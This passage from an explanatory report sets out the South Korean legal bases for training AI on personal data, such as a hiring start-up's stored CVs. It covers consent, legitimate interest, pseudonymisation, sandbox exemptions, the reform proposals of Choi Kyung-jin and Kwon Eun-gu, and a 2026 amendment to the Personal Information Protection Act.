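The company can ask people for consent, but it has to tell them the purpose. Someone who sent a CV to a shipping company in 2023 agreed to be considered for a job, but probably not to let a software company train a product on the CV. Getting new consent from thousands of former applicants is slow, and those who agree may not be typical.

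Article 15 lets a company process personal data without consent if it needs to do so for a legitimate interest that clearly outweighs the person's rights. The processing must also be closely related to that interest and stay within a reasonable scope. In 2024 the privacy commission published guidance accepting legitimate interest as a possible basis for training on publicly available data, such as text from websites. The start-up would find it much harder to rely on this basis for a CV, because a CV is private and its owner could lose a job over it.

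If a company pseudonymises records by removing names and other direct identifiers, Article 28-2 lets it use the records without consent for statistics, scientific research or archiving in the public interest. Research can include private technological development. This may suit the start-up best, because a ranking tool does not need names. It works badly for faces and voices, because the model often has to learn from the identifying details.

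The government can grant a sandbox exemption that lets a company test a product with data it couldn't ordinarily use. In the column *AI, 안전 검증하면서 혁신으로 나아가야*, Kwon Eun-gu (2026), a patent attorney at Yoon & Yang, describes several recent cases. In May 2026 the science ministry allowed a system for treating severe injuries to collect video in trauma rooms, where many patients are unconscious and can't consent beforehand. The developers must ask for consent afterwards and remove identifying details. On the same day, delivery robots were allowed to use original video to make their driving safer. In July, a service that detects phone fraud by comparing voices on the user's own device also received an exemption.

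An exemption covers only the rules the government names in it. The company must still meet its other duties, including any under the AI Basic Act, and pay for damage it causes.

### Proposals to reform the data rules

Koo's own proposals on data could not be found either. However, Asia Business Daily's 2023 profile lists work by his team on the use of big data, large data leaks, and licences for MyData, a scheme that lets people have their records sent to a company of their choice.

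Choi Kyung-jin, a professor at Gachon University and president of the Korean Artificial Intelligence Law Association, made the most detailed proposals at the 2024 hearing. Choi said the existing sandbox mostly relaxed rules on entering a market and did little about laws that forbid particular acts, so it did not help much with personal data. He proposed a separate sandbox where companies could train on original personal data in a secure environment. For copyrighted works, he proposed letting companies train without consent and pay a low but reasonable amount afterwards. Public bodies hold back useful data partly because it contains personal information. Under Choi's proposal, they would license this data to companies, which would take responsibility if their service exposed anyone's personal information.

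Kwon supports the sandbox but raises the main privacy objection to this approach, which is that the patient, the pedestrian and the person on the other end of the phone never applied to take part in the experiment. They may not even know about the risk, which the company chose and may profit from. Kwon therefore thinks a test should examine limits on collecting, accessing and storing data as seriously as whether the technology works. Paying people afterwards, as Choi proposes for copyright, would help as little with medical video as it does with leaked personal data.

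The Assembly adopted a version of Choi's first idea on 20 August 2026, when it amended the Personal Information Protection Act. A company will be able to develop AI with personal data it collected lawfully if pseudonymised or anonymous data would not be enough and the project serves a recognised public or social need. It must take stronger security measures, and the privacy commission must approve the use. The amendment takes effect six months after promulgation, so it cannot apply before late February 2027.

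This gives developers access to data that they could previously use only inside the sandbox, but officials still make the decision. A developer of fraud detection software would probably still prefer this to another temporary exemption. The hiring start-up is unlikely to benefit, because it can remove the names from its CVs and would struggle to show that society needs another way of ranking applicants.
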